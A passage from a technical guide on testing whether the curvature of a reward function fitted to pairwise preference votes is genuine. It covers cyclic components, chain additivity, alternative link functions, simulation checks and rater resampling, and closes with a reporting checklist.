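Fitting software returns a Hessian even when the votes contain no information about curvature. The five checks below, run in order, catch most false curvature. The first two use only vote shares, so an analyst can run them before fitting any curve.

### Can one reward function explain the votes?

Suppose that raters compare answers of 200, 300 and 400 words in all three pairs. The log-odds are 2 for 300 words over 200, 2 for 400 over 300, and 1 for 400 over 200. Under a single reward function, the last figure would have to be 4. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split such data into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic component, which no scores can reproduce. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of votes on the pair. A weighted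 regression finds the scores $s$ that minimise

$$\sum n_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2 .$$

The fitted differences are the score part, and the residuals are the cyclic component.

With three items and the same number of votes on each pair, the cyclic component of each step is a third of the total log-odds around the loop. The loop from 400 to 300 to 200 words and back to 400 has a total of $2+2-1=3$, so the cyclic component is 1 per step. Subtracting it leaves score differences of $1$, $1$ and $-2$, which are consistent because they sum to zero. The cyclic component's share of the squared log-odds is $(1+1+1)/(4+4+1)=3/9$, or 33%.

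Apart from the lengths, this example comes from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026), which uses it to show that a cyclic component can exist without a cyclic ranking. In every pair, most raters prefer the longer answer, so a search for rock-paper-scissors patterns would find nothing. But curvature depends on the sizes of the gaps. The second difference at 300 words is 0 when calculated from the two neighbouring pairs, −3 from the two comparisons with the 200-word answer, and +3 from the two with the 400-word answer (own calculation). Whenever the loop sum is not zero, the estimated curvature depends on which pairs the analyst used.

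A design without loops always passes this check, because its cyclic share is always zero. The number of independent loops is the number of pairs minus the number of answers, plus one. If raters compare every answer with one reference answer, there are no loops, so the check misses the false curvature that this design produces when raters differ in sensitivity. The second-difference design has no loop either, unless raters also compare the two outer answers. The eight-pair design has one loop, which passes through all eight answers (own calculation).

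If raters have compared every pair, checking all the triangles is enough. Otherwise, longer loops need checking too. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every triangle is consistent but the outer loop is not. They also separate inconsistency in triangles from inconsistency in longer loops. When nearly all the inconsistency is in triangles, they suggest trusting the order of items far apart in the ranking but not the order of close neighbours. This is a problem for estimating curvature, which often depends on comparisons between neighbours.

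### A small cyclic share in real votes

Xing ran this check on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the items are language models. After he dropped ties and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes remained, giving 43 independent loops. Because sampling noise alone creates some cyclic component, he fitted a Bradley-Terry model, simulated the votes from it 2,000 times, and computed the cyclic share each time. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The share in the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008), which rejects the hypothesis that a single set of scores generated the votes.

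The result depends somewhat on how the data are handled. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06, and it lost significance when sparsely compared pairs were also included. The votes come from many people and prompts, so differences in taste could produce the same pattern as uneven attention.

A cyclic share of 4.2% hardly matters for ranking models, but it could matter a great deal for curvature, which is a small difference between large numbers. For example, if the score part rises by 1 per step across three equally spaced lengths and a cyclic component with a share of 4.2% is added, the second difference is 0, −0.89 or +0.89, depending on which two pairs the analyst uses (own calculation).

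Larger cyclic components can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's three-item example from earlier, suppose 60% of raters prefer a 400-word answer to a 300-word one, 60% prefer it to a 200-word one, and 88% prefer 300 words to 200. The 400-word answer wins both of its comparisons, but a Bradley-Terry fit with equal votes per pair ranks the 300-word answer first. The cyclic share is 31% (own calculation). Xing proves that the reversal occurs for small log-odds and reports that it persists for log-odds as large as these.

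Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so an analyst who wants to run this check has to set aside some triples of answers and collect many votes on each pair.

### Models that keep the cyclic component

If the check fails, the analyst can fit the cyclic component along with the reward. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, add a cyclic term to the log-odds, with a prior that shrinks it towards zero unless the votes support it. They warn that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to wins and losses does not cleanly recover the score part, even when every pair gets equal votes. For example, if the log-odds are 1.5 for 300 words over 200, 0.5 for 400 over 300 and 1.4 for 400 over 200, the score part has a second difference of −1, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives −0.93 (own calculation).

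Their model also accepts measured attributes of each pair. If these attributes are the columns of the quadratic regression, their coefficients are the gradient and the Hessian. The remaining terms absorb cycles and any non-quadratic part of the scores (own inference). The resulting intervals for the Hessian allow for cycles, unlike those from a plain regression. Okahara and colleagues tested the model on simulations and two datasets on animal dominance, so its performance on human preferences is unknown. They also caution that its estimates for pairs nobody compared are extrapolations.

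Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build the same idea into a neural reward model. In its basic form, the log-odds are

$$r_i - r_j + v_i^\top W v_j ,$$

where $v_i$ is a learned vector of length one for answer $i$, and $W$ is a matrix with $W^\top=-W$, so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 57.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 70.1% to 71.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with Bradley-Terry.

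Differentiating $r$ alone in this model can give the wrong curvature. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors $v$ average to zero. Huang and colleagues report an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model and acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore contain some of the ranking. Adding $v_i^\top W \bar v$ to $r_i$ before computing second differences restores that part, where $\bar v$ is the average vector over the answers being compared (own calculation). The model also clips $r$ to a fixed range, which creates a kink at each limit and zero curvature beyond it.

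For comparisons that yield a number, such as an amount of money, Singh and Davidov provide a lack-of-fit test and a method for finding the smallest set of three-item cycles that explains the cyclic component. The analyst can use those cycles to choose which answers to reread.

### How the choice of features hides cycles

Whether a dataset passes the first check also depends on how finely the features distinguish answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One arises because the features merge answers that people can tell apart, and the other because no single reward can fit the preferences as seen through those features. In the paper's example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of votes, so the log-odds around the loop sum to $3\ln 2$, or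 about 2.1. A feature that gives two of the answers the same value hides the cycle, but the model must then predict an even split on a pair that splits two to one.

They prove that as features become richer, the first loss can't grow, while a lower bound on the second can't shrink. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and votes on chatbot answers, the total loss was often smallest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

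People's preferences can contain cycles that a check in coarse features misses. Suppose an analyst groups answers by length alone, finds no cycles, and then adds the number of worked examples as a feature to estimate a mixed derivative. The added feature can expose cycles that were averaged away within the length groups, so the analyst needs to repeat the check with the features used for the Hessian (own inference).

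### Do log-odds add along a chain?

The second check applies the loop sum to three answers $a$, $b$ and $c$, chosen in order along the direction of interest. The log-odds of $a$ over $c$ should equal the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ plus the log-odds of $b$ over $c$.

In the pooled example, where half the raters are careful and half guess, each one-unit step has log-odds of 0.80. The two steps add up to 1.60, but a direct comparison of the outer answers gives 1.05, a discrepancy of 0.55. The variance of the estimated discrepancy is the sum of $1/(np(1-p))$ over the three pairs, where $n$ is the number of votes per pair and $p$ is the probability that a vote favors a given answer in the pair. Detecting this discrepancy with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 374 votes per pair, or 1,120 in all (own calculation).

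Wider steps make careless mistakes easier to detect. If raters press the wrong button in 5% of votes, steps of one unit produce a discrepancy of 0.09, which takes about 16,000 votes per pair to detect. With steps of two units, the discrepancy is 0.71, and 490 votes per pair are enough (own calculation).

When the outer comparison falls short of the sum, as it does in both cases, likely causes are mistakes or differences in sensitivity between raters. If it exceeds the sum, raters may be ignoring differences they consider too small to matter. A wrong link function can produce either pattern. Running the test separately on short and long answers can show whether a different link would solve the problem. Under any link shared by all pairs, two chains with the same vote shares on their steps must have the same share on the outer pair. If steps of 69% give an outer share of 74% for short answers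 but 80% for long ones, no common link can fit both (own inference).

Some distortions pass both checks. As the last section showed, comparisons of close pairs remain additive when attention fades steadily with length. Xing points out that they also remain additive when people habitually prefer familiar formats or concise answers, if that preference acts like a bonus attached to each answer. The fitted reward then includes the bonus, so its Hessian includes the bonus's curvature.

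### What survives another link or another scale?

The third check is to refit the same votes with other link functions. In the running example, 82% of raters prefer 300 words to 200, and 62% prefer 400 to 300. The table shows what different links imply about the reward at 300 words (own calculation).

| Link | Slope | Curvature | Curvature divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
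| Gaussian | 0.61 | −0.59 | −0.98 |
| Logistic with 5% mistakes | 1.16 | −1.20 | −1.04 |
| Cauchy, which allows more errors on wide gaps | 0.98 | −1.14 | −1.17 |

The size of the curvature varies by a factor of two, but its ratio to the slope varies much less. The curvature is negative under any link function shared by all pairs, because 82% is more than 62%.

Comparisons with an anchor lack this protection. In the pooled example, the false second difference of −0.55 disappears once the link includes a 25% mistake rate, so an analyst with only these comparisons should not report diminishing returns.

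Checking the curvature on a different feature scale takes two separate tests. The first restates the fitted curvature in the new units with the chain rule, which can change its sign, as shown earlier. In log-length, the running example has diminishing returns only above 200 words. The second test fits a new curve that is quadratic in log-length and converts its curvature back into words. If that curve passes through the true rewards at 200, 300 and 400 words, it gives −0.91 at 300 words, close to the true −1. At 600 words, outside the data, it gives −0.12 (own calculation). The curvature at 300 words therefore changes little with the formula, but any figure for 600 words comes from the formula rather than the data.

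### Does the method invent curvature, or lose it?

In the fourth check, the analyst simulates votes from a reward whose curvature is known. This adapts Xing's Arena test, which simulated votes from fitted scores. The curvature version has four steps.

1. Fit a reward with no curvature in the chosen features, along with each rater's sensitivity and mistake rate.
2. Simulate votes from that fit, using the same pairs, the same raters and the same number of votes per rater.
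3. Run the entire analysis on the simulated votes, including any choice of features, penalty or length scale.
4. Repeat about a thousand times and compare the real estimate with the simulated ones.

The real estimate fails the check if it lies well inside the simulated range, and the method fails if the simulated estimates don't centre on zero. Step 1 has to include differences between raters. In the pooled example with an anchor, simulating raters who all have the same sensitivity would produce second differences around zero, so the false −0.55 would look like real curvature. If half the simulated raters guess, the simulation also gives −0.55, which shows that this value can arise without curvature (own inference).

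Some claims need a comparison that keeps part of the fitted curvature. To test whether a supposed peak is really a ridge, the analyst should simulate from the fitted reward with the eigenvalue for its flattest direction set to zero and the other curvatures unchanged, rather than from a reward with no curvature (own inference).

Next, the analyst simulates feedback with a known curvature and checks whether the method recovers it. Repeating this with a true curvature of zero, half the estimate, the estimate and twice the estimate shows how the recovered value depends on the true one. Ideally the two are equal. This test would expose several of the mistakes described earlier. For example, fitting everyone's ideal point from two votes each returns twice the true curvature, and a Gaussian process with a 50-word length scale returns about a tenth of it. If one run has a standard error of 0.1, the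 average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.02 (own calculation).

The planted reward should sometimes have a different shape from the one the method assumes. A quadratic fit will recover a planted quadratic well, but this is little evidence of how well it will recover other shapes, such as the straight-sided reward $-\ln\cosh(x-4)$.

Simulations also include only the rater errors that the analyst thinks of. When nobody has measured how attention changes with length, the analyst can calculate how fast it would have to fade to explain the whole estimate. In the running example, curvature divided by slope is −1 per hundred words at 300 words. For a straight-line reward to produce that ratio, raters' sensitivity would have to fall by 63% with every additional hundred words (own calculation), which is hard to believe. Fading attention could much more easily explain a ratio of −0.1.

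### Would other raters give the same curvature?

The last check computes confidence intervals for the Hessian's eigenvalues by resampling raters, as described for quadratic fits. Resampling votes within a fixed set of raters would show only how consistently those raters answer, and would miss the possibility that other raters' votes might give a different curvature.

The difference can be large. With 2,000 comparisons in the eight-pair design, noise in the votes gave a standard error of 0.15 for the second derivative in length. Suppose this derivative also varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. The full standard error is then about 0.21 if 50 raters cast 40 votes each, and about 0.35 if 10 raters cast 200 each. Resampling votes within raters would give about 0.15 in both cases (own calculation).

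The analyst should repeat the whole fit on each resample. If the model has a sensitivity or an ideal point for each rater, a rater drawn twice should count as two people. If the claim is about answers in general, the analyst should resample prompts as well. The method fails with very few raters. The willingness-to-pay study had five, which allow only 126 different resamples (own calculation). With so few raters, showing each person's curvature separately is more informative.

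Sorting the eigenvalues by size also biases the estimates. Suppose a peak is round, with both eigenvalues at −1. If the standard errors are 0.2 for the diagonal entries and 0.14 for the mixed derivative, the estimated eigenvalues will average about −0.82 and −1.18 (own calculation), so the peak will look about 1.4 times as sharp in one direction as in the other. Resampling alone doesn't reveal this error, just as it doesn't with quadratic fits in many features.

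To avoid the bias, the analyst can use half the raters to find the sharpest and flattest directions, and the other half to measure the second derivatives along them (own inference). The analyst can claim that the point is a peak only if the interval for the flattest direction lies entirely below zero. If that interval includes zero, the point could be a peak, a ridge or a saddle.

### What a credible report must state

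- The features, their units and the region in which raters compared outcomes.
- The pairs compared, the number of votes on each, and the number of raters.
- The link function, any allowance for mistakes, and whether the claim concerns the sign, the ratios or the size of the curvature.
- The number of independent loops, the cyclic share with its noise threshold, and the result of the chain test.
- The estimates under at least one other link and one other feature scale.
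- The curvature the method finds when there is none, and how much of a planted curvature it recovers.
- Intervals for the eigenvalues from resampled raters.
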